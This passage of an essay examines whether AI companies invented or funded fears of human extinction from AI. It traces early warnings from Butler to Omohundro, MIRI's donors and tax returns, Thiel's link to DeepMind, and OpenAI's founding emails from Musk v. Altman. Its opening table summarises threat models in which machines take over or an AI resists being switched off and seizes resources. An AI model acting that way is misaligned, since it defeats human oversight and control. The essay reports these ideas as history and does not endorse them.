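| 1863 | Butler | Displacement: machines rule and people live on as their domestic animals | None; he farmed sheep | None in machines |
| 1951 | Turing | Loss of control: machines outstrip people and take over | University of Manchester | Slight: the firm Ferranti sold a computer based on the university's design. Pushes towards praise of computers, hardly towards fear |
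| 1959–1970 | Good | Extinction, as one possible result of machines that design better machines | British government; later Oxford, the Atlas Computer Laboratory and Virginia Tech | None known, though IBM issued the 1959 lecture |
| 1960 | Wiener | Loss of control, up to the destruction of a country | MIT | Popular books on cybernetics. Pushes towards drama |
| 1960–1964 | Samuel | No threat, since machines have no will | IBM | Pay from IBM. Pushes towards reassurance |
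| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman machines within 30 years, with extinction possible | San Diego State University | Science fiction novels. Pushes towards drama |
| 2000 | Joy | Extinction or replacement, from robots and from two other technologies | Sun Microsystems | A founder's shares in a computer company. Pushes against warning |
| 2001–2008 | Yudkowsky | Extinction, unless people first learn how to give an AI the right goals | The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that he helped to found | Pay from donations. Pushes towards alarm |
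| 2002, 2003 | Bostrom | Extinction through badly chosen goals | Yale, then Oxford | None in an AI business |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Loss of control: AI resists being switched off and seizes resources | Self-Aware Systems, his own small firm | A start-up working on AI. Pushes towards making AI look powerful |

### Authors who had something to sell

At least one of the early authors in the table had a financial interest in computing. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made workstations and servers, and he had far more money in computing than anyone else on the list. He published his essay near the height of the boom in internet shares, but it would have done little to help Sun sell computers. He argued that people should stop some of the research that better computers make possible, and said that his own work might be helping to build the tools that would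 replace our species.

Omohundro ran a company that worked on AI, and he wrote that AI systems would be formidable unless people designed them very carefully, which was work his company could hope to do. His warning looks a good deal like criti-hype, but it doesn't support the claim that AI companies invented the concern about extinction, because the others had described the danger years before him.

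Vinge and Wiener sold books, and a frightening idea helps sell a book. If that counts as a financial stake, nearly everyone who has ever published a warning had one. But it differs from the stake the critics have in mind, because a novelist can profit from readers' excitement about a danger without anyone investing in building it. Yudkowsky's living depended on donors. Finding out what they wanted for their money would require funding records, because publication dates don't show it.

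Excluding every author with any stake in the issue would remove Vinge, Joy, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. It would leave Good in 1959 and Bostrom in 2002, who both explicitly mentioned extinction and explained how it might happen.

### What the dates settle

AI companies invented neither the fear of extinction from AI nor the conclusion, convenient for them, that the danger is a reason to build quickly. In 1966 C. Maxwell Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior machine would rise to world domination, and that this alone guaranteed that somebody would build one. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten people's existence, but that people had little choice except to rush ahead, since a culture that stood still would eventually fall to a virus or an asteroid. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes both. Companies that now say they must build dangerous machines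 before somebody worse does are repeating an argument that is decades old.

These early texts prove that the extinction concern existed and that able people took it seriously, but not that it was common. Good's lecture and Vinge's paper had small audiences, and a list of warnings leaves out everyone who wasn't worried. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's timeline, which stops at 1993, called it cherry-picked for this reason. When someone asked who had criticised these ideas before that date, nobody mentioned Samuel, who had done so in Science in 1960 and in Fortune in 1964.

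The dates in the table also aren't evidence for or against the claim that AI companies amplified the concern, because they would be the same whether the companies caused nearly all of its later spread or almost none of it.

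## Who paid the early risk organisations

To support the claim that AI industry money gave rise to extinction concerns, someone would have to find a funder with an AI business to promote who paid the first risk thinkers before they formed their views.

Four organisations employed many of the people who wrote about extinction from AI before there were chatbots. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in California, was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in 2014. MIRI is the best test of the claim because Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and has spent his career there, and because its tax returns are public.

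### MIRI's donors

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated on April 30, 2026, lists donors who have given at least $5,000 and agreed to be listed. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $1,627,000 through his foundation. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, gave $1,631,447. Both men also invested in DeepMind, so the accusation has some basis.

Tallinn and Thiel rank fourth and fifth among the named donors, but the largest donors gave far more. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $15.9 million. It is a grant-maker that mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $5.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, above Open Philanthropy. The list seems to run from the largest gift to the smallest,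 so this investor has probably given more than $15.9 million.

DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on either list. The few businesses listed include Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm ($132,226); Quixey, which made a search engine for apps ($15,000); and Fathom Computing, which worked on hardware for machine learning ($5,500). An AI company could have given anonymously.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has figures from the tax returns since 2010. These are some of them:

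| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Yudkowsky's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $644,669 | Not given |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $103,120 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 | $125,000 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 | $166,490 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $6,508,701 | $599,970 |

Thiel's total is more than twice what the institute received from all its donors in 2010, so he was an important backer of a very small organisation. The paid-origins claim is about those early years, so MIRI's defenders shouldn't dismiss his role because his total is small beside the roughly $61.6 million that donors gave between 2010 and 2024.

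Contributions to MIRI fell by 98 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while chatbots were making AI companies much more valuable. Some of that fall occurred because donations from a few cryptocurrency fortunes had raised the 2021 figure and MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. Even so, if AI investors had been paying MIRI to frighten people because fear sold AI, they would have had reason to pay more in those years.

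Yudkowsky's pay rose to about $600,000 over the same period, and a critic may reasonably say that he has a financial interest in alarm. But he published his argument that AI threatens human extinction long before he earned that much, and the money came from donors, not from AI sales. The returns also list Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose post intensified the argument in September 2026, as a MIRI employee on about $150,000 a year from 2020 to 2022. He therefore probably feared AI before he joined Anthropic.

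The field was tiny. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called MIRI the most important source of both funding and research on how to keep AI from harming people, and noted that MIRI was funded mostly by donations. It received $1.2 million in contributions that year. By comparison, Google had just bought DeepMind for more than $400 million, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people.

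Funders who partly agreed with the institute were also slow to give it money. In June 2010 a post on the blog of GiveWell (2010), which recommends charities to donors, said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But the post did not present the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor. GiveWell later helped to create Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest named funder. So the people behind most of that money had looked at the institute when it was poor, accepted part of its case and declined to recommend it. Their later funding can't have produced the views they had read before they gave it.

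### An institute founded to build AI

Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, started the institute to build AI, not to campaign against it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes the institute's first mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do.

Yudkowsky already thought the stakes were extreme. In what he called his default scenario, the first AI able to improve itself would potentially gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world". But he seems to have believed then that people could make such a system friendly, and he wrote at length about how to do it. Later the institute stopped trying to create advanced AI or speed up its arrival, and worked on the dangers instead. Burden and colleagues can't say exactly when this happened, though Yudkowsky has said he considers most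 of his writing from before 2002 obsolete.

 

Yudkowsky has said that he regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete.

The institute's first donors were paying for an attempt to build superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with critics' claim that it produced fears of doom for the benefit of investors. Its defenders are right that it warned early about the race to build superintelligence, but it had also hoped to win that race, so it did have something to gain. Someone who expects to build the most important machine in history has a stake in people believing it's possible, even if he works for a charity and never sells anything.

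The fear of AI and the ambition to build it both came from the belief that machines could soon become far more capable than people. A critic could fairly say that the risk thinkers began as enthusiasts and helped spread the enthusiasm. But that criticism is about hype, and it could be true even if nobody had paid them.

### Thiel, the institute and DeepMind

Thiel is the accusation's best case, because he funded both the warnings and a company that the warnings were about.

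Peter Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, according to Keach Hagey's Sam Altman biography *The Optimist*, which is quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. Yudkowsky had already been publishing on the subject for years, including a long 2001 proposal for giving an AI good goals. Thiel owned shares in Facebook and in Palantir, a data-analysis company he had co-founded, but neither sold general-purpose AI, and DeepMind was founded five years later.

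In February 2006 Peter Thiel offered $100,000 to match other people's donations, and in May 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. (Both dates come from a directory entry, Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, and are less reliable than MIRI's own total.) He also helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference first held at Stanford in 2006.

Thiel told the 2007 summit that an investor's only sensible bet was that superhuman AI would arrive and go well, according to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017). He said people who predict the end of the world won't make much money even if they are right. If AI did go well, one company or team might become "worth more than everything else put together", and the investor should own part of it.

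His statement is unusually good evidence because he made it three years before he had an AI company to promote and long before anyone accused him of anything. He thought superhuman AI was plausible and would make its owner unimaginably rich, though he didn't think of doom as a product. An institute full of people who took superhuman AI seriously was a good place to look for its future owner.

DeepMind's founders came to the summit in 2010 looking for money. Shane Legg introduced Demis Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, the newsletter Millicosm's review of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Accounts differ on where Hassabis won Thiel's backing. LittleSis places it at the summit. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), relying on The New York Times, places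 the pitch at a party in Thiel's house, where Hassabis caught his interest by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess. Both accounts could be true if the two men were introduced at the summit and talked about chess later.

Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the investment in DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end, according to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026). By late 2012 Thiel had lost interest in investing more. A second *Book review* of Mallaby, on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to the price and his feeling that DeepMind had become too mainstream.

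The gifts came first, by about five years, and they benefited the investor by helping to pay for the summit that introduced him to DeepMind. But the benefit came from who attended. Nothing here suggests that DeepMind was worth more because Yudkowsky said AI might kill everyone, and Google is unlikely to have paid $400 million on his recommendation. The benefit is hard to separate completely from the warnings, since the danger was one of the reasons people at the summit took the technology so seriously, but the investor could have had the same introduction at a conference of pure optimists.

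The better-supported charge against the institute is that a man who already feared AI helped to create an AI company by introducing its founders to their first big investor. This is almost the reverse of the claim that AI companies paid to create the fear.

Thiel doesn't seem to have thought he was paying for warnings. A speaker biography from about 2014, published by SMU, a university in Dallas, says he funds the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and doesn't mention risk. When someone asked him around then whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk was, he answered that he was "super pro-technology". *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, a forum post with a transcript, summarises him as less worried than Musk because he thought general AI was very distant.

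Thiel was harsher in a later talk to the Oxford Union, transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little caution. When he got back in touch with its people in 2015, they no longer seemed eager to push AI forward, and he concluded that they had turned into something like Luddites. As confirmation, he cited an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky proposed that humanity, having no hope of survival, should aim to die with more dignity.

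In August 2024 Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the effective altruists were "winning the arguments" (the passage is in *Thiel on AI and racing with China*). Effective altruism is a movement of donors and researchers, many of whom worry about AI. In September 2025 Thiel said in a lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

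Thiel's Antichrist lecture is weak evidence of his motives in 2005, because a donor can turn against people who once served him well. His Oxford recollection is more relevant, but he had reason by then to distance himself from the institute, and he exaggerated how optimistic it had been. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk appeared in 2008, while Thiel was still a supporter. The recollection is believable because it fits the talk from 2007. Thiel paid for people who wanted to build superhuman AI carefully, and he became disillusioned as they came to put caution ahead of building it.

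### Oxford, Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute

Bostrom's institute at Oxford began with money from James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and consulting about information technology and had endowed a school there to study the problems of the century. In 2002, three years before the institute existed, Bostrom had already published his list of ways humanity might die out. The institute's largest grant came in 2018, when Open Philanthropy offered up to about £13.4 million over three years. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

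The Cambridge centre has a clearer link to an AI investor, because Jaan Tallinn, who had a stake in DeepMind, co-founded it and supplied the seed money. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrected the claim that he had invested from the start, saying that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. At the price Google paid for DeepMind, that stake was worth roughly $4 million, less than the $5 million or so that he and his grant-making fund have given MIRI alone.

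The astronomer Martin Rees, another co-founder of the centre, would have been an odd partner for Tallinn if the aim was to advertise superintelligence. In 2003 Rees had placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophets of superhuman machines, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues add that he compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. The centre has also studied pandemics, climate change and other dangers that don't help sell software.

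Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, but Musk made it famous. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. The institute has been called "Musk-backed" ever since, although Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 was far larger. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a partly machine-written directory whose figures need some caution, puts that gift at $665 million. Buterin, the institute's biggest donor by a wide margin, made his fortune from Ethereum, not from an AI company.

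### Did Musk's gift come too early to be suspicious?

Musk had owned shares in DeepMind before Google bought it, and he co-founded OpenAI eleven months after his $10 million gift, so critics had grounds to ask what he wanted in return. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey that sorts objections to AI risk by their supposed mistakes, argues that this conspiracy theory fails because Musk gave the money two years before anyone made the accusation.

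The date of an accusation is not evidence of what a donor was thinking two years earlier, because an improper motive could have gone unnoticed at the time.

The date is probably wrong too. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), which Pueyo seems to have finished by the end of 2016, includes a chronology that already mentions the interpretation that Musk's gift was meant to pre-empt bad publicity. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that safety research can't be a scheme to collect money, since humanity would be better off if the problem turned out to be easy and the researchers all lost their jobs. They are right that humanity would be better off, but people sometimes put keeping their jobs first, so the argument doesn't rule out a financial motive.

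A better defence would compare the gift with Musk's business interests when he made it. Google had bought out DeepMind's shareholders a year before. OpenAI did not exist yet, and it began as a non-profit. Musk had said on television in June 2014 that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, not for the return, but he had reason to say this whether or not it was true. His car company, Tesla, did use AI and stood to lose from strict rules, so the theory that he made the gift to head off such rules isn't absurd. His private letters to OpenAI's other founders are much better evidence of his motives than the date when someone first suspected him.

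Pueyo argues that research on superintelligence treats the danger as the technical problem of making a machine's goals match its programmer's, and rarely questions the economic system in which firms build the machines. Rich men from the technology industry would be comfortable funding such research. This could be true even if every donor and researcher was sincere, because donors choose among ideas that already exist.

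Yudkowsky had framed the danger of AI as a problem of goals by 2001, before Thiel, Tallinn or Musk paid for any work on it. They can't have originated this view, though their money may have helped it outgrow its rivals.

### A grant to OpenAI and shares in Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI and $30 million over three years for OpenAI. The second grant, eight times the size of the first, made it an important backer of a company trying to build advanced AI.

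Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for its head, Holden Karnofsky, and hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It got no shares, because OpenAI was still a non-profit. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Both Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic.

The money went from people worried about AI to an AI company. Critics are right to find this cosy, but it counts against the claim that AI companies paid for the early risk organisations. It fits better with the DeepMind story, in which worried people helped a company get started because they hoped the right builders would be careful.

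The most serious conflict of interest came in 2021. That May, Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first round of investment and that Moskovitz had also invested. EA Crux Project attributes more than half of all spending on AI safety to Coefficient Giving, which depends on Moskovitz, and describes Tallinn as the main source of another large fund. If these estimates are even roughly right, the investment made two of the most important donors to AI safety part-owners of a leading AI company.

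Neither has published what his holding is now worth. At the $2 trillion valuation reported before Anthropic's planned share sale, a 0.1% stake would be worth $2 billion. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his stake into a non-profit vehicle, which reduces his personal financial interest, but the causes he funds would still benefit from Anthropic's success.

The order of events is similar for most of the people who both gave to risk organisations and backed AI companies:

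| Donor | Gifts to risk organisations | Money for AI companies | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | MIRI, $1.6 million, from 2005 | DeepMind, 2010; a pledge to OpenAI, 2015 | The gifts |
| Tallinn | MIRI, $1.6 million; seed money for the Cambridge centre, 2012 | DeepMind's later rounds; Anthropic, 2021 | Unclear for DeepMind; the gifts for Anthropic |
| Musk | Future of Life Institute, $10 million, 2015 | DeepMind, before 2014; OpenAI, from December 2015 | DeepMind, then the gift, then OpenAI |
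| Moskovitz, mostly through Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute's grants, 2015; MIRI, $15.9 million | Grant to OpenAI, 2017; shares in Anthropic, 2021 | The gifts |
| Alameda Research | MIRI, $132,226, before about May 2021 | Its sister company FTX bought Anthropic shares in 2022 | The gift |

Most of these donors became interested in the danger before they had an AI investment to protect. This fits the view that the worry led them towards AI companies, and doesn't fit the paid-origins claim. Musk is the partial exception, though he no longer had his first stake by the time he gave. But a donor's motives can change once he owns shares, so the table offers much less reassurance about what happened after 2021 than about the origins of the extinction concern.

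### Money in 2025 and 2026

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely funds. Early in 2026 Moskovitz gave $10 million, nearly 17 times what MIRI had raised in all of 2024, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Moskovitz supplied about 71 per cent of these donations.

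MIRI doesn't say whether any of this money came from selling Anthropic shares. Both men were rich before Anthropic existed, and Moskovitz could have donated from his Facebook money. But early investors in Anthropic are again among MIRI's main supporters, which is relevant when judging what MIRI says about AI companies.

Employees of AI companies also give, in much smaller amounts. The donors MIRI thanks for giving about $5,000 or more to the fundraiser include János Kramár, who has published research from Google DeepMind.

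If these donors expect MIRI to help Anthropic, they are spending their money poorly. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would stop all companies at once from racing to build superintelligence. It would forbid Anthropic to build the product that presumably accounts for much of its valuation. An investor who wanted favourable publicity could buy it from people who don't call for a ban on his company's main project, though it is possible that extreme demands are harmless when nobody expects them to succeed, and that they make the technology sound impressive.

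Much more money may be coming. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The pledges are to charity in general, and nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety. If a large part does, researchers who judge whether Anthropic is safe could come to depend on its share price, which would give them less reason than MIRI's early staff had to say they had nothing to gain.

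## What company founders said in private and under oath

Private papers are better evidence of what a funder believed than tax returns and grant lists, which only record who paid whom. A chief executive who speaks to reporters or a parliament chooses words for their effect, and has less reason to do so in a diary or a note to a colleague. If he warns the public of a danger that he privately thinks is nonsense, someone who reads enough of his papers should find signs of his disbelief.

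Cigarette companies are the standard example. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s made public millions of pages of their internal papers, including a 1969 memo in which someone at Brown & Williamson wrote that doubt was the company's product. Historians could then compare what the companies told smokers with what their staff had written. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, described the pattern with Erik Conway in *Merchants of Doubt*. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, connects the book with Oreskes's later work on the oil industry.

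### The ExxonMobil study

Supran and Oreskes (2017) later quantified that comparison in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They sorted 187 of the company's documents, from internal memos to advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion columns) in The New York Times, by how easily the public could read them. For each document, they recorded whether its writers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people, doubted it, did both or took no position. One of the two read every document. To check that the result did not depend on the reader, both then judged the same 36 documents independently, and they agreed on the overall position of 89 per cent of them.

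Because early doubt was reasonable, Supran and Oreskes excused doubt that the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubt that people were the cause in documents up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995.

| Type of document | Number that took a position | Acknowledged human-caused climate change | Only doubted it, without that excuse |
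|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 35 of 47 | 66% | 17% |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% | 81% |

The 80 per cent figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance. Without it, only 3 of the 18 internal documents simply acknowledge human-caused warming, while 11 mix acknowledgement with doubt and 4 express only doubt. Even on this stricter count, 78 per cent of the internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 19 per cent of the advertorials.

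A more serious difficulty is that nearly all the internal documents are from before 1990, while nine of the doubting advertorials appeared in 1997 alone, so the company might have changed its mind in between. But its own scientists were contradicting the advertisements in journals during the same years. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) answered V. Swarup's published criticism of the study, and in an addendum Supran and Oreskes said they were now even more confident that the company had misled the public.

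Exxon's staff privately accepted a danger that the company questioned in its advertisements. If AI warnings are a sales pitch, we should expect executives to privately doubt the danger they advertise, or at least to discuss how useful advertising it is. People who compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies tend to overlook this difference.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the court file

Nobody has papers on this scale from an AI company, but a lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's public. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it $38 million, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, when he already had a competing company, xAI, and accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026.

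*Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits published up to May 1, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces many of the emails in full.

Musk was afraid of AI before any of these emails. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his house in November 2014 and, with researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory, tried to talk him out of his warnings, but Musk was not persuaded. Metz relied on what guests told him later, which is weaker evidence than a letter from the time, but Zuckerberg's public remarks are consistent with this account. In April 2016 a New York Times reporter asked Musk to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called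 his fears "hysterical" and complained of people who "fearmonger". Musk replied that powerful technologies can do both good and harm, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI.

Facebook had opened its AI laboratory in December 2013 and was hiring. Zuckerberg, who ran one of the largest companies in the AI business, apparently did not see alarm about extinction as good for that business in 2014. His opinion of Musk's fears did not stop the two men from cooperating once they had a common competitor. In December 2024 he texted Musk that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had written to California's attorney general in support of the lawsuit.

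### Altman's proposal in 2015

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who was then running the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded that almost certainly no one could. Since it was probably going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would give its technology to the world through some kind of non-profit and pay its researchers like the staff of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

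This is an early version of the argument that AI's danger is a reason to build it. Altman made it before he had a laboratory or a product, but he was also asking a very rich man for help, and the argument gave him a reason to do something exciting.

He sent his detailed plan on June 24. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

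Near the end Altman turned to a letter about regulation that he and Musk had evidently been discussing. He proposed waiting until the laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off it, and suspected that more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all." This is the clearest case in the 2015 emails of somebody planning how to present the danger. Somebody would time the letter this way if they wanted publicity for a new laboratory, or if they wanted regulation and thought lawmakers would listen more closely to people who were building AI.

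Other proposals would have restricted the founders themselves. In October Altman suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws requiring the directors' approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. He would have had little reason to write the danger into contracts if he thought it was only a slogan. Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest existential threat in the near term, "action should follow belief", and he offered the laboratory as much of his time as it could use, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla.

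### What they planned to tell the public

The founders discussed publicity at length in their emails, and they mostly meant to reassure people about the laboratory, not to sell it with fear. Musk wanted a name that didn't sound "too ominous", and worried that an allusion to the Turing test would make people think of machines replacing humans. On December 8 he and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening of their launch announcement, the only part Musk expected everyone to read. Both men wrote about benefiting humanity and spreading AI widely, without mentioning extinction or loss of control. The finished announcement did say further down that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly.

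OpenAI's founders knew that a noble purpose could help them. Musk said that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. Brockman hoped to move the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, and added in brackets that this was the best way for them to become a leading research institution. When DeepMind tried to outbid them for their first employees, Altman reported that the recruits were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The founders still raised everyone's salary by $100,000. The following April, Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer, and described OpenAI as a non-profit trying to develop safe AI. Huang promised it one of the first.

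An exchange from January 2, 2016 shows unusually clearly how OpenAI's founders' beliefs differed from their advertising. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had written to Musk that giving AI away to everybody, as OpenAI was promising, might be very dangerous. Musk forwarded this to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, agreed that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with enough computers. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." They were promoting openness while privately expecting to abandon it, and the reason they gave for abandoning it was the danger of AI.

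### The fight over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than donations would bring in, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he wanted the right to appoint four directors. One proposal gave him 51.2 per cent of the shares, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each.

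In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they would give up shares and personal control to work with him, but that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do about as much as a person). They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Musk was afraid that Hassabis would create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could. They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive.

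Musk replied that this was the final straw. They could leave and do something on their own or continue as a non-profit, but he would not fund them until they promised to stay. In August he had told his money manager, Jared Birchall, to keep withholding his usual quarterly gift of $5 million.

Brockman and Sutskever's letter is some of the best evidence in the court file that OpenAI's founders believed in what they were building. They risked losing their main donor by sending it, and people don't usually fight over absolute control of a machine they regard as a marketing story. But they feared that one person would control the machine, while the extinction concern is that nobody would. In his own private letters, Musk repeatedly expressed the fear that DeepMind and Hassabis would rule the world, and mentioned extinction much less. Most of these emails therefore don't prove that the founders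 feared extinction.

Musk's fear of Google also led him to a conclusion that suited his car company. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was headed for certain failure against Google. Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla the previous summer, wrote that the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and use Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and said that Karpathy was right. In February he told his aide Shivon Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. In the same conversation, Zilis wrote that a good future was very unlikely unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. She was writing to her employer about a matter they both wanted kept quiet, so her remark was very unlikely to be advertising.

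### Brockman's journal

On May 4, 2026, Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about his private journal. According to Atkins (2026), Brockman had asked himself "What will take me to $1B?" only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

Brockman wasn't writing for an audience, so his journal is good evidence that he wanted to be very rich, but not that he thought the danger was imaginary. The journal would support the amplification claim only if he had connected his wish for wealth to talk of extinction, for instance by writing that such talk would make OpenAI more valuable.

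In August 2018 Altman sent Musk the terms of a proposed for-profit partnership, with a note saying that he wasn't doing this for the money and would probably take no shares. Birchall told Zilis that the terms were hard to reconcile with the "noble cause for humanity" narrative. He described OpenAI's idealism as critics do, as a story for investors. But he was judging it from outside, and he meant the story that the founders weren't in it for the money, which is different from the claim that AI might kill everyone.

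Supran and Oreskes had two readers independently code Exxon's documents. Nobody has yet done this for these exhibits, so the sorting below is rougher than theirs.

| Date | Document | Sincere concern, strategic use, or both |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman proposes a laboratory to Musk | Both. He gives danger as a reason and asks for help |
| June 2015 | Altman suggests delaying the letter on regulation | Both, with the emphasis on strategy |
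| November 2015 | Altman plans safety rules for the bylaws and contracts | Mostly sincere, since the rules would bind him |
| November 2015 | Musk offers his time | Sincere. He expected the news of his involvement to shock people |
| November 2015 | Brockman describes the launch message | Both, in a single paragraph |
| January 2016 | Sutskever answers Hassabis's warning | Sincere about danger, strategic about openness |
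| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever object to Musk's control | Sincere, but about dictatorship |
| 2017 | Brockman's journal | Neither. He was thinking about money |
| January 2018 | Musk supports joining OpenAI to Tesla | Both. He feared Google, and Tesla would have gained |
| February 2018 | Zilis wants somebody to slow Hassabis down | Sincere, but about one man's power |
| August 2018 | Altman says he will probably take no shares | Both. Going without shares is costly, but he was writing to a donor |
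| August 2018 | Birchall comments on the "narrative" | Strategic use, as a sceptic saw it |

### Did Altman tell Musk what he wanted to hear?

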